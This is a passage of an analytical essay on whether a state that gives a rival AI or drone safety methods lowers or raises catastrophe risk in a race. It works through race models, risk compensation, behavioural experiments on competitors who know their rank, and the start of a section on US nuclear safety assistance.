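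The paper's historical cases give its model limited support. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the supposed missile gap and the launch of Sputnik as cases in which beliefs about a rival's progress drove a race. They add South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states that know they are far behind don't try to catch up. These cases match the model's predictions, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. States also get civilian nuclear technology for staying in the treaty and risk retaliation if they start a weapons programme, so being far behind is only one of their reasons for restraint.

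### Does the danger come from a cliff in the prize?

A common objection to Armstrong and colleagues' result is that it depends on a sudden jump in the payoffs, because a state that performs even 0.001 better than its rival is certain to win. Two well-matched states that know each other's capabilities know exactly what performance it takes to win, and each will give up a great deal of safety to reach it. Secrecy helps in the model because it leaves each state unsure what performance is enough. If something else already creates that uncertainty, secrecy adds little, and a bit more information about a rival probably does little harm.

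Luck is one reason the more capable side may not win a race. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call it unrealistic to assume that it certainly will. They give the example of graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor. Enrico Fermi was the first to use it, but Soviet scientists, who were behind, had already made the discovery and failed to apply it to their nuclear programme. They also observe that leading AI laboratories published results about their capabilities and still invested a lot in safety, which the older model would not predict. The laboratories could have had other reasons to invest in safety, such as customers who want reliable products.

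Winning also matters less, and η is lower, if the second state to field an AI system still gets much of the benefit. When η is 0.5 and µ is 1.44, public information is safer even if the better performer always wins. The average risk is 31%, compared with 36% under private information.

The objection is convincing for most technologies, but the model depends on what the competitors believe. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Two governments that both believe this and think the race is nearly over may act as though the loser would get almost nothing, even if the benefits would be widely shared.

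### Who is harmed, and whose safety counts

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every competitor a payoff of 0 after a disaster implies that the disaster affects them all equally. This is reasonable for an AI system that escapes human control worldwide, but less so for ordinary military AI accidents. If the recipient's drone sinks one of the giver's patrol ships, the giver loses sailors at once, while the recipient loses something only if the giver retaliates. A recipient that bears less of the harm would choose less safety than the formulas predict.

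In the basic model, the loser's precautions make no difference because only the winner deploys its system. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead treat overall safety as a weighted average of both states' levels. They find that risk rises with the loser's weight, whether capabilities are public, private or unknown. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and has more reason to rely on the other's. This version is closer to a contest in which both sides test and field drones for years before either has clearly won.

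In a race model where losers can also cause a disaster, the least capable states become more careful, since their choices matter even if they lose. Moderately capable states become the most reckless, and they are more likely to win than the weakest. This result suggests that policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. A state that is behind may therefore have a good reason to send its safety methods to the rival in front.

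### The missing case of a gift

Both models compare a case where everyone's capabilities are private with one where everyone's are public, and competitors never choose what to reveal. A one-sided gift of safety methods falls between these cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues name voluntary disclosure as a subject for later work. Both models also hold constant how much competitors must give up for safety, which a gift of methods is meant to reduce.

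Neither formula applies to a gift. The giver can't use Δ/η because it doesn't know the gap, and x/(1 + η) is the right choice only if the recipient doesn't know the giver's capability either.

A rough calculation shows how different the result could be. Suppose the better performer always wins, enmity is 0.9, and a giver with capability 1.2 has already chosen a safety level of 0.63, which suits private information. Its performance is then 0.57. The recipient learns the giver's capability from a gift and infers its safety level and performance.

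- A recipient at 1.1 can overtake with a safety level of 0.53, so the risk of disaster rises from 37% to 47%.
- A recipient at 0.7 can overtake only with a safety level of 0.13. It still prefers this to losing, which would be worth 0.06, and the risk rises to 87%.
- A recipient at 0.2 can't overtake even without any precautions, and the risk stays at 37%.

Here the recipient at 0.7 is the most dangerous of the three, because the giver has left it a target that it can only just reach. If both capabilities were public, the recipient at 1.1 would be the most dangerous, and the race against the recipient at 0.7 would carry a risk of 44%.

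These figures describe only the recipient's first reply. A giver that foresaw the reply would cut its own safety before making the gift, and a recipient that expected this would adjust in turn. A full model would have to find the point at which neither wants to change, and let the giver decide whether to make the gift.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop their AI. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms could avoid all risk by advancing no faster than safety research does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. They assume the firms seek profit, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

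In one version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its new system. A firm can use the delay to race ahead in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices and speeds up. If the risk of disaster is low enough, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, they can sustain it with any delay. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain pacing only if the delay doesn't exceed a certain length.

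Values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations give an example of that limit. Safety advances at half of a firm's top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the discount rate is 3. If disaster strikes at a constant rate of 0.8 whenever capability is ahead of safety, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 0.35 units of time. With a longer delay, a firm does better by breaking away.

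Openness makes restraint easier in this model, because a firm that knows it will be caught quickly has less to gain from cheating. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the result in a short review of models of AI races. The result supports regular, mutual disclosure, but it doesn't settle what a single gift would do. Both firms in the model face the same delay and know that they start level, and each learns whether the other has kept to a shared pace. A gift reveals a level of capability that the recipient may never have known about, and it doesn't oblige either side to reveal anything later.

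An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also models delayed information, but the delayed news is that a rival has stopped for good. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sorts races between states by the size of the gap between them and how much harm a catastrophe would do. In one case, the frontrunner would rather pause, but the laggard still gains by racing to catch up. That case is a useful warning to a giver that expects its rival to copy its restraint, although the states in the model don't reveal or hide anything.

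*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a case where only one side has private information, as with a gift of safety methods. One state is on its way to a decisive advantage in AI, and its rival doesn't know whether it would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. To keep the rival from attacking first, the state tries to show that it wouldn't, for instance by restricting its own later choices or giving something up in advance. The rival is unsure of the state's intentions but not of its capability, so the model can't show what happens when a gift reveals capability.

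Work on ordinary contests addresses strength more directly. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (2022) examines whether a player can gain by signalling its capabilities to an uncertain opponent, and cites a 2013 model by Epstein and Mealem in which an informed contestant can hide its abilities or reveal them fully. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022) gives the equations of a 2016 contest model by Zhang and Zhou. In that model, everyone knows how much the first contestant values the prize, but only the second contestant and the organizer know how much the second values it. Each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A contestant that values the prize four times as much behaves like one for whom effort costs a quarter as much, so the value can represent capability.

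Let the giver be the contestant with the secret, and suppose it is equally likely to be level with the recipient or four times as strong. The equations then give the following results:

| | Recipient's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Giver's strength stays secret | 0.21 | 0.69 (average) |
| Recipient learns that they are level | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Recipient learns that the giver is four times as strong | 0.16 | 0.80 |

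As in the race models, the recipient tries harder when it learns that the race is close and eases off when it learns that it is far behind. If the giver is already known to be at least as strong as the recipient, always disclosing its strength lowers average total effort slightly, from 0.69 under secrecy to 0.65. If the giver is instead known to be at most as strong, with equal chances of being level or only a quarter as strong, disclosure raises average total effort slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35. However, effort in this contest can't cause a disaster, and the contestants have no safety to give up for it.

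## When the signal outweighs the benefit of cheaper safety

A gift of safety methods can change both how much performance a state gives up for safety and what the two states know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues' race model varies only what the states know. Adding the performance given up for safety to the model lets us compare the two effects. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and its percentages don't estimate the risk of any real race.

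### One calculation with both effects

In the original model, each unit of safety lowers a state's performance by one unit. Suppose instead that it lowers performance by c units, so that k = x − c·s. Then c is 1 without the shared method and 0.5 with a method that gives the same safety for half the loss in performance. Suppose also that the method is new to both states, both adopt it, and the better performer always wins.

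If both states know the gap, the laggard has to make up Δ by cutting its safety. Each unit it cuts now frees only c units of performance, so it must go Δ/c below the leader's safety level. Overtaking is worth s − Δ/c to the laggard and losing is still worth (1 − η)s. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of

min(1, Δ/(cη)).

If each state knows only its own capability, halving the cost has the same effect as doubling every capability in the race. The leader then chooses

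min(1, x/(c(1 + η))).

The table gives the risk of disaster for a leader with a capability of 1.2, a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.9.

| | Gap stays hidden | Both states know the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No shared method (c = 1) | 37% | 89% |
| Shared method (c = 0.5) | 0% | 78% |

Sharing the method lowers the risk from 37% to zero if the giver can do so without revealing the gap between the two states, but raises it to 78% if sharing reveals the gap, even though safety now costs half as much. If the two states already knew they were close, sharing reveals nothing new and lowers the risk from 89% to 78%. A giver therefore needs to know what its rival already believes before it can tell whether sharing would do harm.

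### How cheap safety has to become

A gift that reveals the gap breaks even when the leader is as safe afterwards as it was before. Setting Δ/(cη) equal to x/(1 + η) gives the break-even cost,

c* = (1 + η)Δ / (ηx).

The gift lowers the risk only if the method brings the cost of safety below c*. For the leader at 1.2, c* is about 0.18 at a gap of 0.1, 0.35 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.53 at a gap of 0.3. Halving the cost is therefore enough only at a gap of 0.3. If delay is the only cost of safety, a test package that cuts four months of work to one lowers c to about 0.25. That is still above c* at a gap of 0.1, and the risk there is 56%.

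c* reaches 1 at a gap of about 0.57. At larger gaps, revealing the gap never makes the leader less safe, whatever the cost of safety. The formula applies to leaders whose capability is below 1 + η. A more capable leader stays completely safe after the gift only if the cost is at most Δ/η.

The break-even cost also depends on enmity. At a gap of 0.1, it is 0.25 when enmity is 0.5 and 0.18 when enmity is 0.9. When a state minds losing more, the method has to be better to make up for what it reveals.

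A gift may not be certain to reveal the gap. In the worked example, the expected risk after sharing is 78% multiplied by the chance that both states learn the gap before choosing their safety levels. This is below 37% if that chance is below about 47%. At a gap of 0.3, sharing helps even if it is certain to reveal the gap, because the risk is then 33%.

### When the giver doesn't know the gap

A giver can't calculate c* without knowing the recipient's capability, but it can estimate the gift's average effect. Suppose a leader with capability 1.2 thinks its rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.2. If sharing a method that halves the cost always reveals the gap, the average risk is 19%, compared with 37% without the gift. The gift raises the risk in about 24% of these races, all with gaps below 0.28.

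The next table gives the average over all pairs of capabilities between 0 and µ, at an enmity of 0.9. The last column is the highest cost at which a gift that reveals the gap still lowers the average risk.

| Capability range (µ) | No method, gap hidden | Method at half cost, gap hidden | Method at half cost, gap revealed | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 49.5% | 15% | 28% | 1.00 |
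| 2.00 | 30% | 8% | 21% | 0.75 |
| 5.00 | 5% | 1% | 9% | 0.27 |

When µ is 1.44, any saving in the cost of safety is enough to outweigh the signal, because public and private information are equally dangerous to begin with. When µ is 5, the method has to remove almost three quarters of that cost. States in such a race are already fairly safe when they know little about each other, so there is little room for cheaper safety to help, and a close race can still go badly if both sides know it is close.

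So when µ is small, the signal doesn't usually cancel the benefit, even in a model that makes knowledge of a close race very dangerous. It does when the giver has good reason to think the recipient is close behind and doesn't know it.

### A giver that already has the method

In the calculation so far, both states' costs fall together. But a real giver will often have used its method for some time, so its own cost is already 0.5 and only the recipient's falls from 1 to 0.5. In that case, the gift can increase the risk even if it reveals nothing.

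Suppose both states already know that the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.9. Before the gift, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which lowers its performance by 0.125. The laggard starts 0.1 behind, so it can overtake only if it gives up less than 0.025 of its own performance for safety. Each unit of safety lowers the laggard's performance by 1, so its safety level would have to be below 0.025. Winning would then be worth less than 0.025 to the laggard, while losing is worth 0.025 (0.1 × 0.25), so it has nothing to gain by overtaking.

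After the gift, the same 0.025 of performance buys the laggard a safety level of 0.05, and overtaking becomes worthwhile. To discourage it, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.22. The general formula for the leader's safety, up to a maximum of 1, is

Δ / (c_leader − (1 − η)·c_laggard).

The denominator rises from 0.40 to 0.45, so the leader's safety falls from Δ/0.40 to Δ/0.45 and the risk rises from 75% to 78%. The recipient's safety also falls slightly, because in this limit Emery-Xu and colleagues have the laggard choose (1 − η) times the leader's safety level. This relation also holds when costs differ.

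The harm is small at an enmity of 0.9 but much larger between less hostile rivals. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader is completely safe before the gift, because a laggard that must give up twice as much for the same safety would rather lose to a safe rival than win with an unsafe system. After the gift, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the risk rises from zero to 60%. The leader's advantage in safety methods had protected both sides by making its lead hard to challenge.

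Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find a similar problem with subsidizing one competitor's computing power. In their model, competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and someone who wants to prevent a disaster can subsidize one or more of them. A small subsidy to one competitor can lower safety, but a large enough one can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the favoured competitor gets so far ahead that it can be careful. Where performance makes safety much harder to achieve, Jensen et al. favour subsidizing the more productive competitor, since helping the weaker one brings the two closer together and encourages both to neglect safety. Unlike a safety test, computing power directly improves performance, so these results support the warning about narrowing a gap more than any of the percentages above.

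### When the loser's systems can also cause a disaster

The reason to offer a rival safety methods is to prevent its accidents, which can happen whoever later wins the race. In the one-sided case, those accidents never happen, because only the winner deploys its system and the leader always wins, so the gift seems pointless.

In Jensen and colleagues' main version, each competitor can cause a disaster independently, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of each side's chance of not causing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 80% for the giver and 50% for the recipient, which makes the joint chance 40%. If a shared method raises the recipient's chance to two-thirds, the joint chance rises to 53%. The gift would then do net harm only if the giver's own chance fell below 60%. If only the winner deployed and the giver were sure to win, the recipient's safety would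 not affect the outcome, so even a small fall in the giver's safety would make the gift harmful.

This makes sharing look better, but the example assumes the recipient's behaviour doesn't change. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, spreading the responsibility for safety raises the total risk because each side is tempted to rely on the other. A shared method doesn't remove that temptation, but it does make precautions cheaper for the recipient, whose accidents the giver can't otherwise prevent. For ordinary military accidents, that benefit is probably the more realistic basis for judging the gift.

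### Using safer technology more riskily

The combined calculation also favors safety methods because the leader in it puts all the performance that better methods save into extra safety. While the gap is hidden, the leader at 1.2 gives up 0.63 of its performance for safety, and it would keep giving up that much as each gain in safety required a smaller sacrifice, until it was completely safe. Real states might use part of the saving for speed or power.

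Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk with an activity once it becomes safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies it in a race where states learn about a technology over time. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If the most powerful version becomes safer, a state that was waiting may decide to use it, and its rival may then feel pressure to take more risk too.

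In one of their examples, a leader is one step ahead of a laggard, enmity is fairly low, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time the leader deploys it. Stafford and colleagues look at the safest equilibrium. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. Below 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Solving the model with their settings gives these results:

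| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Risk that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4% |
| 19% | 10% |
| 16% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% |

A method that lowered the first figure from 25% to 16% would more than quadruple the overall risk. Even a cut to 5% would leave the overall risk slightly above its starting level. This effect does not involve a signal, since both states can see each other's knowledge throughout.

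The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the warning to races where competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. The paper's main example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that the weapons are good enough while substantial risks remain. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share results until the results would reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

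How often compensation goes that far is uncertain. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents an interactive model and describes a puzzling scenario in which everyone learns about a breakthrough in AI safety, yet the systems in use a few years later are just as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel the whole benefit, as companies accept more risk to outdo their rivals. But the group considers a net increase in risk very unlikely in practice, because that result needs restrictive assumptions. Stafford and colleagues get an increase more easily, partly because the states in their model choose among a few distinct versions, so a slight improvement can lead a state to deploy instead of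 waiting. This fits decisions about whether to field a type of weapon at all better than gradual changes to a weapon already in service.

Both models imply that safety methods help most where competitors are already reckless. Modeling Cooperation describes companies at a performance boundary, where further gains are too expensive to pursue, so better safety methods make their systems safer. Stafford and colleagues find that high enmity has a similar effect, since bitter rivals may deploy their most powerful weapons whatever the risk. But high enmity also means that a method must do more to make up for revealing a close race. The giver should therefore worry more about the signal with a bitter rival and more about compensation with a milder one.

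The kind of help also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a lower risk of disaster makes restraint harder to sustain, while faster safety research makes it easier. In their illustration with a disaster rate of 0.8, permanent restraint is possible if each firm sees the other's progress immediately. This requires a minimum rate of 0.5, so a fail-safe that cut the rate to 0.4 would make permanent restraint impossible. If a better simulator instead sped up safety research from 0.5 to 0.7 of top speed, the minimum would fall to 0.3, and at a disaster rate of 0.8, unrestrained racing by both firms would no longer be a stable outcome in the version of the model where firms respond only to current capabilities and safety.

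### What the result depends on

High decisiveness accounts for much of the harm in the first table. If decisiveness is 5, so that luck often decides the race, the gift that left a 78% risk leaves about 10% when both states know the gap is 0.1. Without the method, the risk would be 55%. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, public information is also safer on average at that level of decisiveness, so a gift that revealed the gap could reduce risk through both the method and the information. The warning applies mainly to the end of a race, when both sides can see what remains to be done.

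Full revelation is also a strong assumption, because a gift reveals the giver's capability to the recipient but not the recipient's to the giver. Suppose a leader with capability 1.2 shares the method and chooses complete safety because it expects the gap to stay hidden from both sides. A recipient 0.1 behind that works out the leader's capability can then overtake with a safety level of 0.8, so the risk is 20%, compared with 37% without the gift. A recipient 0.4 behind can overtake only with a safety level of 0.2, so the risk is 80%. The gift therefore raises the risk at gaps between about 0.18 and 0.45. If the giver foresaw the recipient's reply, the result would move back towards the case where both know the gap.

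Revealing a lead also differs from sharing the discoveries behind it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that publish all their capability findings at once slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead of the others. A safety gift that reveals a lead without sharing it leaves the recipient with something to catch up to. Real releases come late and incomplete, according to the same paper. A state is even less likely than a company to publish everything about its weapons.

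The calculation also assumes that every unit of safety costs the same. Jensen and colleagues allow safety to become harder to achieve as performance rises. In one of their examples, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by 1.5% for the same computing power, doubling the computing power for both reduces the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%. If it lowers safety by only 0.5%, doubling improves the odds by about 19%. A method that works well on today's drones may therefore save much less on the more capable ones the recipient builds next.

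Finally, the recipient may not adopt the method, either because it suspects a hidden backdoor or because its commanders refuse any delay. If neither state uses the method but both have learned that the gap is 0.1, the risk is 89%, the worst result in the first table. The recipient can learn about the giver's progress as soon as it reads the offer, but its drones become safer only after its engineers implement the method.

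## Experiments on risk-taking when competitors can see who is ahead

The race models assume that competitors respond optimally to a known gap. Real people may not, and economists have studied how people behave when they know they are behind, level or ahead. In most of these studies, every competitor can see the standings. Only a few compare people who can see their position with people who can't, which is the comparison most useful to a giver.

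### A game of safe and unsafe development

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Software paired people at random, and the two in each pair played companies racing each other to develop a technology.

In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance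 of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average.

At the end of the race, only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

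Even at a maximum of 90%, if two players always choose Unsafe, neither gains by switching permanently to Safe alone. Each can expect about 7 points, while a player who always chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival can expect only 5.4. If both always chose Safe, each could expect 59.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and found no difference. Players' boldness in an earlier gambling task did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at who was ahead after these tests, so their results about position are exploratory.

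### How much being behind mattered

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each extra step of lead. The pattern was different when the player had just chosen Unsafe. The table shows what these estimates imply for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level with the opponent.

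| What the two chose in the last round | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% | 50% | 55% |

The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on the top row, where the evidence is weak. If position had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 5% of the time, or 11% if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect for all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

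The rules of the game probably explain part of this. Safe always gains one step, so the leader is always the player who has chosen Unsafe more often, with two extra Unsafe rounds for each step of lead. People who prefer Unsafe therefore end up in front and keep choosing it, which would hide some of the pressure on those behind to choose it too. To separate this preference from the effect of being ahead or behind, an experimenter would have to assign the positions.

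The rival's last choice predicted a player's choice much better than the gap between them did. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. This might matter for offers of safety methods, because an offer is also some evidence that the giver takes precautions itself. If the recipient responds to both its rival's caution and its rival's lead, the caution would be a reason to slow down and the lead a reason to hurry. But the players saw their rivals' actual choices, while a recipient sees only an offer. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the association may not be causal.

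Players in every group saw the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, and the groups differed only in the maximum risk. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they know their position. Because nobody played without this information, it can't show whether seeing it made players more reckless.

### Races with a head start

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) did assign starting positions, but they measured effort instead of risk. Their 94 participants played 470 races in pairs. The first to reach 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20. In each round a player could invest 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both invested, each also gained an extra point from the other's research. Some pairs started level, and in others one player had a head start of two or four points. Both players could always see each other's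 progress.

In theory, level players should both invest the maximum, and a follower two or more points behind should give up. Players did invest most when level, averaging 1.65 to 1.76, compared with 1.47 to 1.54 for leaders and 0.84 to 0.96 for followers. This roughly matches the predicted order, but followers gave up less readily than the theory says they should. Some were only one point behind, where it still makes sense to invest. Players who began with a head start won about 95% of the time.

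Followers also invested about one unit more after a round in which both players had invested and learned from each other. Kassab and Xie take this as a sign that benefiting from a rival's research encourages people to keep investing. If so, a gift that transferred know-how might keep a recipient in a race it would otherwise have left. However, players learn from each other only when both have just invested, so the figure also includes people who would have kept investing anyway.

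An older patent-race experiment gives the theory less support. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a 1987 model by Harris and Vickers in which the results of research are uncertain. Leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind, and the gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment as the model predicts. Level competitors invested more near the finish, but perhaps because players generally invested more as they progressed.

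Kassab and Xie also summarize a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, in which stronger competition led firms that were level to invest more and firms that were behind to invest less. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, players could choose to cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as the finish came near. That fits the models' prediction of danger at the end of a close race, although players in these experiments could not cause an accident by hurrying.

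### Weightlifters who know their rank

Risk can be measured more cleanly in weightlifting, where athletes announce the weight before each of their six attempts. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Failed lifts are common, so ranks change a lot during a competition. An athlete's best and worst interim ranks were 6.4 places apart on average, which let Genakos and Pagliero compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day.

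An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates, which don't correct for earlier results affecting both rank and announcements, were nearer 0.9 kg. The extra risk shrank below sixth place and disappeared below seventeenth. Risk-taking rose most between first and second place, and between third and fourth, where the medals stop.

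Distance mattered as well as rank, with athletes taking more risk when they were close to gaining a place and had little to lose. Most athletes had close rivals both above and below them. Compared with these, athletes with a close rival only above announced 1.2 kg more, and those with a close rival only below announced 1.2 kg less.

Leaders also performed worse. At the same weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first, and Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely reason. The race models leave out this kind of failure because they assume a leader becomes less safe only by choosing to.

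Genakos and Pagliero conclude that revealing relative performance leads those just behind the leaders to take more risk. They show convincingly that rank affects risk-taking, but this conclusion goes slightly beyond their evidence. The standings were public at every competition, so the study can't show whether athletes would have taken more or less risk without seeing them.

### Showing some people a ranking

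Experiments with investors come closer to varying what competitors know about who is ahead. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) gave investment decisions to 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Seeing a ranking led underperforming professionals to take more risk, even when rank earned them no money. Underperforming students did so only when their pay depended on beating the others. In an earlier draft, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) tested 204 professionals with anonymous rankings. Underperformers again took the most risk, and paying people for their rank had no additional effect.

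Learning their position can lead people to take more risk, even when nobody else knows it, at least if they care about being good at their work. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019), in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, tested how publicly announcing the winners or losers affected 864 students and 330 professionals. The announcement made little difference to the professionals, because underperformers were already taking more risk to satisfy themselves. If governments are similar, a secret offer would spare the recipient embarrassment but might not stop it from reacting to the news that it is behind.

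Disclosure can also make a contest less intense. In laboratory contests between three players, letting later players see what earlier ones had invested lowered total investment, although theory predicted a rise. Later players responded aggressively to large investments instead of backing off, and early players learned to invest less.

According to *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, theory suggests that competitors who are behind at the final stage will gamble because they have nothing to lose. The paper also reports a natural experiment with professional teams in a two-stage tournament, which did not show this effect.

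### Do people take most risk when close or when behind?

In race models where capabilities are known, both sides take the most risk when the gap between them is small, and the laggard takes more risk than the leader. So the models fit experiments in which people who are behind take more risk. The test is whether risk falls as the gap widens.

Among weightlifters, the athletes who gamble most are behind but still have a chance. Kassab and Xie found a similar pattern in patent races, where level players made the most effort and followers the least. The 2026 experiment can't show whether risk-taking peaks when players are level, because Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a straight line to the effect of the gap within each row of the table above, and a straight line can't rise and then fall.

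The leaders fit the models less well. In the models, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its own safety to stay in front, but weightlifters in first place are the most cautious of those near the top. This is probably because a heavier lift is a gamble that could move the athlete up or leave the score unchanged, and a leader has little to gain from gambling. In the models, by contrast, neglecting safety reliably improves performance, so a leader under pressure may need to do it as much as the laggard does.

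Unsafe development in the 2026 game is a shortcut of this kind, so that experiment matches the models' structure best, although its evidence on position is weak. The investment decisions are gambles, like the lifts. They are better evidence about a desperate recipient than about a giver trying to protect its lead.

On balance, the evidence supports the models' prediction that a recipient will take more risks if it learns it is just behind. It gives less support to the prediction that a recipient far behind will relax. Followers in the patent races kept investing when they had little chance of winning, so a giver with a large lead should expect some of the same persistence from the recipient.

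### What the experiments leave out

Competitors in these studies learned their positions from a screen or a scoreboard, not from a rival's offer of a safety method. The recipient of such an offer would also have to judge the giver's motives, and might react to the offer itself with gratitude or suspicion.

The players were also very different from states. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and 44% of those they analysed were from South Africa. The competitors most like an expert organization were the weightlifters, whose coaches typically choose the weight, and the professional teams in the two-stage tournament. The studies of these two groups disagree. A defence ministry has intelligence reports, internal rivalries and months to think, any of which could weaken or strengthen the reaction.

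In these contests, accidents hurt only the person who took the risk. When a weightlifter drops the bar, nobody else's score falls. In the 2026 game, a setback hurt only the winner, so when the maximum risk was 90%, a player could do well by deliberately staying slightly behind. Losing doesn't protect a state in this way if its rival's system can cause a disaster for both.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments should try transparency, commitments and monitoring. Their game could also be adapted to test the effect of giving a rival a safety method. Experimenters would hide each player's progress and divide the pairs into four groups. In the first, the leader would give its rival a method that halves the risk of a setback, without revealing the lead. In the second, the rival would learn the size of the lead but receive no method. Rivals in the third group would get both,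 and those in the fourth would get neither. If one player's setback also wiped out the other's earnings, the leader would have a reason to share the method.

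## What happened when the United States offered nuclear safety technology to rivals

Governments have already faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. An accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion could start a war wherever it happened, so a nuclear state has good reason to want its enemies' weapons to be secure. Since the early 1960s, the United States has considered several times whether to help rivals secure their weapons, and has refused in some cases and helped in others.

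In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses archives and 20 interviews to compare four of these decisions, involving the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963, China from 1990 to 1999, Pakistan, and Russia from 1994 to 2007. The United States had much the same motive each time, so the motive alone can't explain why the results differed. Ding sorts the cases in a two-by-two table, by how complex the technology was and how much the two countries had cooperated before. A rival may only need to hear the idea behind a simple device, but a complex one also takes tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that nobody can fully write down. Engineers have to work with their counterparts to pass it on, and they need some experience of each other to avoid giving away secrets.

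Ding's theory explains when such help is feasible. The same cases also suggest what American officials thought they might lose by helping. They could have worried about exposing the design and weak points of their own weapons, teaching a rival to build better ones, or revealing how far ahead the United States was.

### A lock described in a speech

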